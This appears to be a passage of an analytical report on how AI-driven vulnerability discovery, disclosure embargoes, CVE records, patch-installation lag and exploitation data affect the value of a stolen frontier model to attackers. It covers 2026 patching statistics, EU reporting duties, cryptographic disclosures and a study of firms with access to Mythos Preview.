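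Anthropic has not always met its 90-day deadline for publishing flaws. In June, VulnCheck found 10 reports that had passed the deadline without publication and 168 more that would reach it within a month. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers with overdue serious flaws another 30 days, which puts publication in mid-December. Software makers that have seen several deadlines pass may not take a shorter one seriously until Anthropic enforces it.

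Project Zero has tried to create pressure without shortening the embargo. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team discloses, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which company received the report, which product is affected and when the 90-day embargo expires. The technical details stay private. Big Sleep, Google's AI agent, follows the same trial policy. A thief with a good model can learn from such an announcement which product has at least one unfixed flaw. This would be more useful for an obscure product than for a browser or a phone's operating system, where a thief would already expect to find one.

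Until May 2026, Glasswing's terms required partners to keep findings inside the programme, according to Quartz (2026). A company that found a flaw in code it shared with others may therefore have had trouble warning them. Anthropic then let partners share findings, tools and code with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they followed responsible-disclosure standards.

### Numbering and describing the flaws

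When an embargo ends, owners have to learn that the flaw exists and whether their version has it. Many depend on automated tools that read public records, which start with a CVE number.

Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, counted 57,883 CVEs published in the first eight months of 2026, or about 240 a day. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the year's total had passed 100,000 by 18 November. If the two sources count CVEs the same way, about 530 a day were published between the end of August and 18 November, more than twice the earlier rate.

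More CVEs don't necessarily mean that people are finding proportionally more flaws. Zero Day Clock notes that more organisations may now be issuing CVE numbers, which would raise the count by itself. The publication dates are also unreliable. Gooding (2026), in *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*, reports that in 2027 MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the CVE programme, will retire the old system that causes the errors. Anyone who measures how quickly attacks follow publication has to allow for these errors.

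A CVE record may say little about severity or affected versions. In the United States, analysts at the standards agency NIST add this information in the National Vulnerability Database. Poireault (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, explains that the database automatically takes in each new record within about an hour and that the analysts work on it afterwards. At 530 records a day, more than 90 arrive for every working hour of a five-day week. Security professionals were already complaining about stalled uploads in May 2024, when far fewer records were arriving.

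In August NIST asked the public 30 questions about how to modernise the database, and conceded that periodic scans, fixed priorities and manual repair are becoming inadequate. *Change on Horizon for CVE Program* (gHale, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has published a framework for better CVE data, with four dimensions of quality. The programme's legal basis is also unsettled. It had a funding scare in 2025, and *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill that would put the programme under CISA by statute, with a 15-member board.

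Late or missing descriptions of flaws hurt defenders more than they hurt a thief. An owner's scanner can't flag a vulnerable version that the vulnerability record doesn't list, but a thief with a strong model can read the patch instead.

### The European reporting duty

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products sold in the EU to report any vulnerability they know attackers are exploiting. The duty covers hardware and software, from baby monitors to apps (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). It also applies to open-source stewards, organisations that support open-source projects, to the extent that they help develop such products.

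ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the timetable for reporting an actively exploited flaw. The maker sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report follows no later than 14 days after a patch or other remedy is available. The reports go through a single platform to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to the national response teams of countries where the product is sold. In exceptional circumstances, the first team to receive a report can delay passing it on.

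These reports go to authorities and do not by themselves make the flaw public. The duty to report doesn't cover a flaw that a defender's AI has found but nobody is known to be exploiting. If a thief uses a zero-day without anyone noticing, no report is made.

The thief runs a larger risk once a victim notices the attack, because the software's maker then has a day to warn authorities, who can alert other likely targets before a patch exists. This should encourage a thief to use each zero-day on only a few valuable targets. But a thief whose stolen model keeps finding new flaws loses less when one is exposed than an agency whose experts need months to find each one.

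### What shorter embargoes do to a thief

Suppose a thief and a defender find the same flaw on the same day, and the software's maker always releases its fix just before the deadline. Cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 then gives the thief 60 fewer days to use the flaw before a fix exists.

If a maker needs 60 days to fix the flaw and can't be hurried, the thief has 60 days to use it under either rule. Under the 90-day rule, only the thief and perhaps a few others could use it during that time. Under the 30-day rule, everyone can use it from day 30 to day 60, though some owners can protect themselves with a workaround. The thief loses the exclusive advantage halfway through, so the stolen model is worth less compared with a free one, but the thief's targets are no safer unless they act on the warning.

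The open-source backlog suggests that the second case could be common. On 2 November, 4,458 of Anthropic's reports had no patch that the company knew of. If Anthropic had sent its reports at a steady pace since May, roughly 3,500 of these were more than 45 days old. A strict version of the new deadlines, applied to every report, would already have made those public. Judging by curl's experience, many are ordinary bugs or false alarms. Publishing the rest would give attackers a list of open flaws, which would most help those who couldn't have found them alone.

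A shorter embargo therefore works best for companies that fix their own code and send updates automatically. For a project with two volunteers, help with the patch probably does more than a deadline to reduce the number of flaws the thief can exploit. Anthropic promises to include a patch or workaround with its reports where it can, and to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports.

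### Lists of unfixed flaws as a target

That agreed pace means that findings wait until maintainers can take them. By early November Anthropic had about 33,000 candidates that it had not reported to anyone outside its review process, including the 4,100 or so that outside firms had confirmed. Some are duplicates or mistakes. The disclosure clock starts when a maintainer receives the report, so the new deadlines don't apply to unreported findings. Meanwhile, other people can find the same flaws before the maintainers know about them.

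A spy who can get into an AI company to copy a model might also be able to copy the list of flaws found. The list would be useful immediately, because somebody has already paid for the search, a good report gives the flaw's location and the steps to reproduce it, and no data centre is needed to use it. Even a spy agency can fail to protect its hacking tools, as happened when the Shadow Brokers leaked tools from the US National Security Agency. Unlike the weights, the list can't be used to find new flaws, and it loses value with each fix that owners install.

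Anthropic's public ledger is designed to avoid giving such a list away. Before a report is sent, its entry contains only a date and a hash. The ledger adds the status and severity once the maintainer has the report, and the project's name and the type of flaw after the embargo ends. But copies of the readable descriptions still pass through six outside security firms and the inboxes of hundreds of projects. The EU platform also collects sensitive reports, about flaws that attackers are using and that may not have a patch yet. ENISA says the platform has measures to protect confidentiality, though each report also goes to several national teams.

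Handling flaws in public, as the kernel now does, leaves much less to steal, but it also gives up the protection that secrecy offers for flaws that are harder to find. A company that keeps finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them has to guard its list of unfixed flaws about as carefully as its model, or at least the flaws on it that others are unlikely to find soon.

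## From a published fix to a protected system

Installation lag is the time from a fix's publication to its installation on a given system. It determines *a*, the share of the thief's targets that have installed the fix, and it varies widely between machines. A laptop's browser may get a fix the day after release, while a server in the same office gets one after two months and a factory controller never does.

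Organisations usually report the median time to install a fix, which is a poor measure of what an attacker can still reach. Suppose 100 machines have a flaw. Sixty get the fix within a week, 30 more within two months, and ten never get it. The median is a week or less, but on day 60 an attacker can still use the flaw on ten machines. Cutting the time for the first 60 from seven days to two would improve the median but leave the same ten machines exposed. The median also tends to leave out the worst cases, because a company can time only the repairs it has finished.

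### Reading a curve of unpatched machines

A better measure follows every affected machine from a common starting date and records what share is still vulnerable after a week, a month and a year. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* has one of the largest data sets of this kind. Qualys sells vulnerability scanning, and its data come from more than 10,000 organisations. The 2025 set has 527 million records, each covering one flaw on one machine. It includes only flaws on the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, with time measured from the day CISA added each flaw.

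| Still unpatched after | 7 days | 28 days | 91 days | 182 days | 364 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 61.5% | 44.6% | 32.4% | 25.8% | 18.0% |
| 2023 | 70.7% | 34.8% | 19.4% | 11.7% | 7.3% |
| 2024 | 60.0% | 27.0% | 14.6% | 9.2% | 5.1% |
| 2025 | 68.1% | 35.0% | 20.6% | 13.4% | 9.0% |

Each row is a curve that falls as owners install fixes, and the curve is steeper in periods when more machines got the fix. In 2025 it fell by 33 points between day 7 and day 28, but by only 0.7 points between day 280 and day 364. By then, owners had more or less stopped working on the remaining machines, about 47 million records.

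The area under the curve is the average time a machine stayed unpatched. For 2025, this was a little under 70 days in the first year. About half of that time came after day 91, from the one-fifth of machines that were still unpatched by then. Yet the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it was 9 days, which on its own would suggest that the problem was nearly solved.

The mean time to close a flaw fell from 32.0 days in 2024 to 23.6 in 2025, and Qualys concludes that organisations were patching individual flaws faster but had too many of them. However, patching may not have become faster. The mean covers only closed records, and organisations closed 96.4% of records in 2024 but 91.1% in 2025, so the 2025 mean leaves out more of the slow cases. If organisations had matched the 2024 share by closing another 5.3% after 200 days each, the 2025 mean would have been about 33 days, slightly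 longer than in 2024.

When time is counted instead from a scanner's first detection of the flaw on a machine, 58 to 63% of records were still open after a week in all four years. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) relays a suggestion from Verizon's annual breach report that this may be a "speed of light", or upper limit on speed, for any process that needs people to sort, schedule and approve patches. That seems too strong for an average over thousands of organisations, and Abbasi also describes a minority that consistently does better. Qualys also sells automated patching, so it has a commercial reason to call manual patching hopeless.

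The data probably make installation look faster than it is for ordinary flaws, because these organisations pay for scanning and CISA had told them that attackers were using these particular flaws. However, an earlier analysis in the same document, limited to critical flaws, found only 12% of machines still unpatched after 90 days, so the figures depend quite a lot on which records Qualys includes.

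### From machines to whole organisations

Verizon's headline figure looks far worse. CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organisations Verizon studied fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

Verizon's 26% is compatible with Qualys' finding that 91% of machines had the fix after a year, if "fully" means that no vulnerable machine is left in the organisation. If each machine independently had a 91% chance of getting the fix, an organisation with 14 vulnerable machines would have only a 27% chance of fixing all of them. Machines under one owner aren't independent, so this calculation is only approximate. Verizon's figure is more relevant to a thief who needs only one way in.

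These measurements can replace Lohn and Jackson's curve in the earlier estimate. By Qualys' 2025 figures, *a* is 0.65 after 28 days, 0.79 after 91 and 0.91 after a year. With *r* still at 0.6 and *s* at 0.9, the thief keeps 65% of the value after four weeks, 57% after three months and 51% after a year. The older curve gave about 90% after a month and the same 51% after a year. Faster installation therefore reduces the value the thief keeps by a good deal in the first months, but by almost nothing in the long run.

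A careful thief would do better than this, because CISA can list a flaw only after somebody notices an attack. If nobody notices, owners receive the fix as one routine update among hundreds. Most owners in this sample evidently acted after CISA listed the flaw. In 2025, they had patched 12.1% of the records before the listing, compared with 16.6% in 2024. Some could not have patched sooner, because when attackers use a flaw before a fix exists, CISA may list it the day the fix comes out.

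Both data sets end before the period of AI-driven discovery. Verizon's report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), and the number of flaws published each month has since doubled. If owners were already falling behind in 2025, the curve for 2026 is probably higher.

### The slowest systems and the fastest

Some organisations took especially long to fix Spring4Shell, a 2022 flaw in a widely used framework for Java web applications. Qualys found that organisations took 266 days on average, 5.4 times the median, so the median was about 49 days. As with wolfSSL, the makers of products that contained the framework had to update them before customers could install the fix.

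Other flaws took a long time to patch nearly everywhere. The median was 232 days for one in Cisco IOS XE, which runs routers and switches, and 530 days for one in ActiveMQ, which passes messages between programs.

Attackers had a working exploit for a flaw in WinRAR, a common program for opening compressed files, 110 days before the flaw became public in 2023. Organisations then took 137 days on average to fix it, which makes 247 days of exposure. A defender who found the flaw early could have prevented at most the first 110 days, unless owners also installed the fix faster. About 15% of the vulnerable systems were still unpatched a year after disclosure.

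Operators of industrial systems patch even more slowly. The 15% figure for monthly patching that IAPS cites comes from a 2024 survey of 150 respondents by TXOne Networks, a security vendor. In most sectors, operators patch quarterly or less often. At a site that patches quarterly, a fix waits about six weeks on average for the next maintenance date, even if the site installs every fix it has. Of the respondents, 48% named a lack of staff or expertise as a main obstacle and 47% the risk of downtime. A patch that needs a restart can halt a production line, so an operator may reasonably judge the update more dangerous than the flaw. The survey measured how often operators patch, not which fixes they skip, so the true lags could be longer.

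Some industrial equipment will never get a fix because its developer no longer supports it. IAPS warns that AI will find flaws in such equipment that nobody repairs. For these machines *a* is permanently zero, and a defender who publishes such a flaw helps only owners who can disconnect or replace the equipment.

Browsers and phones are patched much faster, because most of them download updates without waiting for their owners to decide. For Firefox, much of the exposure comes before the update is available, in the weeks between a public fix and the release that contains it. Online services can be faster still, because the provider changes the program on its own servers and every customer gets the fix at once. If a thief's targets used only well-run online services and self-updating devices, *a* would rise to nearly 1 within days of a fix, but few large organisations use only these.

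### How a fix points attackers to the flaw

A fix spares attackers from searching millions of lines of code, because the flaw is almost certainly near the change. In an open-source project, the changed lines are public as soon as a developer adds them. With a closed product, an attacker has to compare the compiled versions from before and after the fix, which takes more work.

An attacker most needs a strong model to find the flaw. In Zhang's test, almost all the models spotted the flaw in phpIPAM once they were brought to the right file, and a patch shows an attacker where to look more precisely and for free. So on the day a fix appears, a much weaker model may be able to recognise a flaw that only Mythos Preview could have found. Turning the flaw into a working attack is a separate skill, and Mythos Preview was well ahead of other models at it until GLM-5.3 became available to download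 in August 2026.

Software makers could hide which of their changes are security fixes, but this would mostly mislead system owners. In Xiao and colleagues' Firefox test, Mythos Preview built its exploits without the advisories. Owners have many products to update and rely on advisories to decide which updates are urgent.

Anthropic's decision to publish full details 30 days after a patch instead of 45 looks fairly harmless. Qualys' 2025 curve puts the share of machines still vulnerable at roughly 34% after 30 days and 30% after 45. Waiting the extra 15 days would protect about 4% of machines, and only from attackers who couldn't work out the flaw from the patch.

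### How soon attacks follow disclosure

The most quoted figures on attackers' speed are averages, which a few very early attacks can lower a lot. Qualys cites an analysis by Google's security researchers in which the mean time from a patch to the first exploitation fell to −1 day in 2024 and −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that attacks began before the patch. But if attackers first exploited nine flaws five days after their patches and a tenth 115 days before its patch, the mean would also be −7 days, even though fast patching could have helped with nine of the ten.

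IAPS reports a different series, from the Zero Day Clock scoreboard, in which the average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in April 2026. Part of this drop may come from how the average is calculated. By April 2026, attackers had had eight years to exploit a flaw disclosed in 2018, but only weeks to exploit one disclosed that spring. If the site groups flaws by date of disclosure, the latest average has to be short, and it will rise as attackers exploit more of this year's flaws.

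The share of exploited flaws that attackers were already using by the day of disclosure is more informative, because even installing fixes very quickly could hardly have stopped the first attacks on them. According to VulnCheck figures quoted on longform.social, that share was nearly a third of the 884 flaws known to have been exploited in 2025, up from about a quarter in 2024. Attackers began exploiting the rest after disclosure, when owners could at least have known about them.

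Qualys studied 52 prominent cases with complete timelines and found that in about 46 of them (88%), the average organisation patched more slowly than attackers exploited the flaw. In 29 of the 52, attackers had started by the day of disclosure, so defenders were already too late. Of the other 23 cases, attackers were faster in about 17. Qualys notes that the selection favours flaws that received a lot of attention, and those flaws presumably drew more attackers too.

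The best evidence for 2026 comes from Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Grunewald, Mazumdar and Vanderlee), which covers disclosures and attacks up to August. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. Subtracting zero-days from the totals leaves roughly 31 n-days for 2025 and 53 for the first eight months of 2026, an increase from fewer than three a month to between six and seven. Google's totals are much lower than VulnCheck's, so the two must count differently, but n-days grew much faster than zero-days within Google's data.

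The Google researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare product versions and read patches and announcements, because this is easier than discovering new zero-days (Greig 2026, *Google*). Better monitoring or the doubling of disclosures could also explain some of the growth.

### When defenders' finds become everyone's n-days

For example, an autonomous AI research agent, Hacktron AI, found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which the company disclosed in February 2026 as CVE-2026-1731. Within four days, Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw to break into organisations, and by day seven five more groups were using it. The attackers stole data and installed more malware. By Qualys' curve, about two thirds of machines would typically still be unpatched a week after CISA lists a flaw.

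Nobody has suggested that those six groups had a stolen model or knew of the flaw before the announcement. A defender's AI found the flaw, and the public record gave the groups enough information to exploit it. Owners who installed the fix in the first days are safer than they were, but slower owners now face six groups of attackers when, as far as anyone knows, they faced none before.

As an illustration, suppose defenders find and fix 100 flaws, 40 of which a thief's stolen model would have found. Without the defenders' work, the thief could use those 40 on every machine that runs the software. Once the fixes are public, suppose the thief can use all 100, but only on machines where the owner hasn't installed the fix. On Qualys' 2025 curve, that is equivalent to 68 flaws on every machine after a week and 35 after four weeks. The thief is therefore better off than without the defenders' work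 until about day 24, and worse off after that.

An attacker with a free model gains for much longer, because without the patches they would have found only 5 of the 100 flaws. After a year, 9% of machines are still open to all 100, which is worth as much as 9 flaws on every machine. If each attacker can exploit at most half of the flaws learned from patches, the thief's gain ends after about 13 days and the other attacker's after about ten months.

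Public fixes reveal some information about the flaws they repair, so the thief no longer has exclusive knowledge of them. This makes stolen weights less valuable, especially against targets that update quickly. But owners of systems that update slowly can face more attackers than before the fix was published. Defenders can avoid this only by getting the fix installed or by repairing the code before release, when no vulnerable copies exist.

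### Weaknesses in cryptography

A fix takes longest to install when the flaw is in the mathematics of an encryption method. Most of the flaws so far have been errors in a single program, which the program's maker can correct. But the programs at both ends of a connection have to use the same encryption method, so both must switch to a new one, often with new keys and certificates and sometimes with new hardware.

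On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said these posed no immediate and widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. In its guidance, the NSA also told them to find and remove several cryptographic methods that the government doesn't approve, including some that websites and software makers widely use, but it did not say that anyone had broken these methods.

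A day later Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer. The NCSC had learned of the discovery through classified channels. Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and said it would remain "the domain of national security".

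If post-quantum encryption is the right remedy, as the NSA's advice implies, the replacement existed before the discovery. The US standards agency NIST began choosing post-quantum methods in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024, according to NCCoE's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. An executive order from June 2026 gives US agencies until 2030 to protect their most important systems' key exchanges, until 2031 for digital signatures, and until 2035 for everything else. Even the first deadline is more than five years after NIST published the standards. Britain wants its highest-priority systems moved by the end of 2030, and Whitehouse stressed that this date isn't optional.

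Systems that update themselves are also far ahead in the move to post-quantum encryption. Whitehouse said that it already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic, and that people with reputable services and automatic updates will get it without doing anything. The remaining traffic is presumably harder to change, and the NSA warns that buyers who leave quantum resistance out of new purchases could face costly hardware replacement.

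Even the new methods may not last. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on some problems in structured lattices, the kind of mathematics behind several of NIST's new standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, reports that against the current standards the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already far out of reach. The panel expects the attack to improve, however. NIST (2026) remains confident in the standards and wants organisations to move faster. The panel also advised combining methods based on different mathematics and building systems in which one method can quickly replace another. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* also recommends replaceable methods, which would shorten the lag next time but do little for equipment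 already in place.

A late fix also can't protect what an attacker has already recorded. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt it later. If a spy agency recorded a message in 2026 and learns to break its encryption in 2029, an upgrade in 2028 won't protect that message. Fixing an ordinary flaw stops a thief from using it against the next victim, but a thief who has been recording encrypted messages may still hold years of them after the upgrade.

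Cryptography is therefore probably the strongest counterexample to the claim that defenders can quickly make a stolen model outdated. Officials say that more than one company made such disclosures, so a thief with a model of the same class might well be able to repeat one of the discoveries. The thief also knows from the announcement that there is something to find. Defenders found the weakness first, as far as anyone has said, and have a replacement available, but many systems will stay exposed for years. Whitehouse thinks a state intelligence service could use the discovery, and such services are also the thieves most likely to want the weights.

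### Limiting harm without a patch

Some measures protect a machine even before anyone has found or patched a flaw. Anthropic recommended three in its May update: safer default settings across a network, multi-factor login, and full logs that help owners detect an intruder.

Separating networks does something similar for machines that nobody can patch. If a factory controller has no internet connection and only one guarded link to the office network, an attacker has to take over the office network first and then get through the link. The office part of the Cooling Tower exercise stopped the early version of Mythos Preview, but the newer one sometimes got through. Separation slows a strong model and gives defenders time to notice, but it won't reliably stop it. It also doesn't protect devices that have to face the internet, such as the security appliances at the edge of a network. According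 to Greig, these and similar edge devices accounted for 14% of the flaws Google saw attackers exploit this year.

With such protections, an unpatched machine isn't always exposed. Qualys reports that when it tested supposedly exploitable flaws in place, only a fraction posed a real risk after accounting for other controls. The share of machines an attacker could exploit after a year is therefore lower than the 9% still unpatched, but the survival curve can't show how much lower.

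Memory-safe programming languages remove one large class of flaws before anybody has to install a fix. Such a language checks that a program stays within the memory it has reserved. With that check, FreeBSD's login-credential flaw would have crashed the program instead of giving the attacker control of the machine. According to Passwork, a software vendor, Verizon's report found that 89% of organisations had to patch memory-safety flaws in 2025, three decades after programmers first documented the problem.

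IAPS proposes public grants for rewriting important open-source software in safer languages, arguing that one change by the developer can protect thousands of users who would otherwise each have to act. But rewriting takes years, and the old version stays in use until owners install the new one. A safer language also wouldn't have prevented the wolfSSL flaw that allowed forged certificates, because the error was accepting the wrong kind of hash.

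## What attackers did as defenders found more flaws

Google pre-empted an attack when its AI agent Big Sleep found the SQLite flaw that attackers were preparing to use. If AI lets defenders do this at scale, attackers should run short of zero-days and use fewer of them. The number of zero-days they use is a better test of this than the share of published flaws they exploit, since that share can fall when defenders publish many flaws that no attacker was using.

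The number of exploited flaws is an imperfect measure because catalogues include only the attacks that somebody noticed. Better monitoring can raise the count even while attackers are using fewer zero-days. And if a defender unknowingly fixes a flaw that a spy agency has been secretly using, the record counts that flaw as unexploited, even though fixing it is about the best result a defender could hope for.

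### What the firms with Mythos Preview published

The most detailed evidence comes from Mosk, who used public records to compare 13 firms that had access to Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic's terms bar the Chinese firms from using any of its models. The 13 are Project Glasswing's twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The comparison covers October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch.

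The method subtracts one group's proportional change in monthly disclosures from the other's. The difference is the effect of access if both groups' disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate. By this estimate, access raised a firm's disclosures by about 120%, or roughly 36 extra flaws a month on a starting average of 29. As a check, Mosk repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, and the effect disappeared, as expected.

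The number of high-impact flaws rose the most, to about two and a half times its earlier level. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as those that a crash reveals. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms weren't clearing out old reports. Before getting access, the average firm published about 4 flaws a month that its own staff had found, and afterwards it published 32.

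The size of the effect depends a good deal on which firms are used for comparison. Relative to 26 large firms from outside China, disclosures rose by only about 40%. That comparison has to end in May, before Anthropic expanded the programme, and the effect measured against Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months. Some of the 26 may already have had the model, because Anthropic gave about 40 unnamed organisations access in April. Oracle, one of the 26, published 67 flaws a month in April and May, up from 28 before the launch.

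Chinese firms couldn't use Anthropic's public models either, so some of the increase may be due to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. When Mosk allows for this, the effect of Mythos Preview falls from 120% to about 63%.

According to Mosk, Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported a similar jump in July in CVEs of high or critical severity at 21 large technology firms. So the biggest software makers almost certainly began to publish many more serious flaws around the time they got the model. But Epoch AI's analysis counts disclosures, so it doesn't show whether attackers had fewer flaws to use.

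### Fix times and the researchers who moved away

More findings could have made vendors slower at fixing each one. Mosk checked this using records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' findings to vendors and publishes them once a fix has shipped. Relative to other vendors, firms with access took no longer to fix flaws than before, and the estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which pass fixes on to their own users, still took a median of one day to fix a flaw.

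This can be true even though open-source maintainers had patched only 12% of Anthropic's reports by November. Mosk can time a repair only if the vendor has finished it and published the flaw, and most of the vendors with access are among the largest companies in the world. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, while Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Many of those flaws may still have been waiting for a fix, in which case the study's fix times would not include them.

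Outside researchers responded by shifting to other vendors' code. Most sell their findings through bug bounties, and they now had to compete with vendors that could search their own code with a better model. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than the comparison predicts, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. They were no less likely to be active in a given month.

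These percentages describe small numbers. For the researchers most dependent on Glasswing firms, the fall is about one flaw every two years, and some of it may continue a drift that began in 2025. This still helps defenders slightly, because it raises *r*, the chance that they find a thief's flaw first, in code that the firms with the model weren't scanning, but attackers have the same reason to move to that code.

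### Why a smaller share need not mean fewer attacks

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. Mosk found that this share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. Most of the fall was in zero-days, the flaws that attackers were already using on the day of publication. Their share fell by about 70%.

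But the number of exploited flaws hardly changed. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

In an invented example, a firm publishes 100 flaws a month, and attackers are already using two of them, so the share is 2%. The firm then gets a better model and publishes 200 more flaws that nobody was using. Dilution cuts the share by two thirds, to 2 in 300, or 0.67%, but attackers still have the same two flaws and can break into the same machines. With pre-emption, the scan would have caught one of the two before attackers could use it, and the number in use would have fallen from two to one.

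Many zero-days enter the record because somebody caught an attack, whereas scans add flaws that somebody went looking for. As a firm scans more, the share of recorded flaws discovered through attacks will therefore fall somewhat, almost automatically.

Dilution may not explain the whole fall in the share of flaws exploited. The Glasswing firms published about 340 flaws a month before the launch and about 675 a month in April and May. If attackers exploited 6.5 of each month's flaws in both periods, the share would fall by about half, from 1.9% to 1.0%. Mosk's estimate for the same three-month measure, which compares the Glasswing firms with large non-Chinese firms, is a fall of about two thirds. The difference could reflect a real drop in attacks, but it is also well within the range of chance.

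The extra flaws do not appear to have been harmless. Mosk checked them against a public scoring system that predicts how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and they scored as high as earlier ones. The number with public exploit code also rose by about two thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms, which roughly matched the rise in disclosures.

That second result may be too high, because the study dates exploit code partly by when someone created a repository for it on the code-sharing site GitHub. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake exploits written by AI are now common for prominent flaws. The most common reason VulnCheck's reviewers reject a GitHub repository is that it contains no exploit code.

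If the extra flaws were about as useful as the old ones, attackers probably didn't exploit them because they lacked the time. Mosk thinks attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws that benefit them most. This is consistent with attackers exploiting far fewer critical flaws than are published each year.

### Why pre-emption is hard to see after six months

The study shows that attackers weren't using the extra flaws. This has to be true for pre-emption to work, but it is also true of flaws that no attacker would ever have found. Mosk doesn't claim to have shown pre-emption.

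The test of the number of zero-days is weak. It uses the large non-Chinese firms as the comparison, so it ends with flaws published in May 2026 and covers only two months of access. The central estimate is a 29% fall in zero-days, but Mosk's standard error gives a 95% range from a fall of about 73% to a rise of about 84%. The result is therefore compatible with a great deal of pre-emption or with none.

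More months of data will help, but slowly, because the Glasswing firms together have only about four zero-days a month, or 24 in six months. If zero-days turn up at random, chance alone would often move the six-month count to 19 or 29, and the count would have to fall by about 40% before anyone could be confident that something had changed.

Attackers can also keep using old zero-days for some time after new ones become harder to find, if their stock is as long-lived as the one RAND studied. Before the launch, attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September, as Mosk points out.

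One weakness of the Chinese comparison is that outsiders detect attacks on Chinese products much later. The first evidence appears a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the day of publication for Glasswing firms. In the main window, Mosk found only eight flaws in Chinese products that attackers had exploited within three months, against 59 at the Glasswing firms. Because there were so few events and only 13 firms had access, Mosk calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established".

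Nor does the study follow fixes to users' machines, so it can't show how many customers remained open to attack.

### What Google and VulnCheck counted

Google's September report, by Grunewald and colleagues, covers all vendors and shows no fall in zero-days. The average rose from 8 a month to 11, but much of that rise came from August, which had 22 (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). Without August, the average would be between 9 and 10.

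For comparison, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. At 11 a month, 2026 would end with about 130, well above that range. At the average pace from January to July, it would end with about 113, still a record, but by a smaller margin. Neither total would support the claim that defenders' AI had already depleted attackers' supply of zero-days.

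Google's figures also show that monthly disclosures doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed this year, according to Markovic. The number of exploited flaws still rose. Those that Google rates as high-risk increased from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in eight months, and their share of all exploited flaws grew from about a fifth to more than half.

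VulnCheck's catalogue is larger. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 flaws first reported as exploited between January and June, compared with 884 in all of 2025. The share that attackers were exploiting by the day the CVE came out fell from 29% to 23%. That fall no longer looks like the start of pre-emption when the shares are converted to counts. The table gives these counts using VulnCheck's breakdown, with the 2025 figures halved to make the periods comparable.

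| First known exploitation | 2025, average half-year | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the day the CVE came out | 128 | 116 | −9% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 40 | 75 | +88% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 114 | 156 | +37% |
| More than a year later | 160 | 148 | −8% |
| Total | 442 | 495 | +12% |

The number in the first row fell by 12, which could easily be chance. That row's share fell mainly because attackers exploited many more flaws in the weeks and months after publication. The share was also 23.6% in 2024 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 2026*), so 2025 may have been an unusual year.

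As the second row shows, attackers exploited nearly twice as many flaws within a month of publication as they had in an average half of 2025. That increase is too large to be due to chance, though VulnCheck may also have become quicker at collecting reports. Google, whose catalogue uses different rules, also recorded growth in n-days, so this is probably the most reliable result in the 2026 data.

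Google's count of zero-days rose, while VulnCheck's fell slightly. The two counts may not really conflict. VulnCheck's period ends in June, before the jump in August. Its first row also includes some flaws for which the software's maker had released a fix before the CVE came out, and those aren't zero-days in the usual sense.

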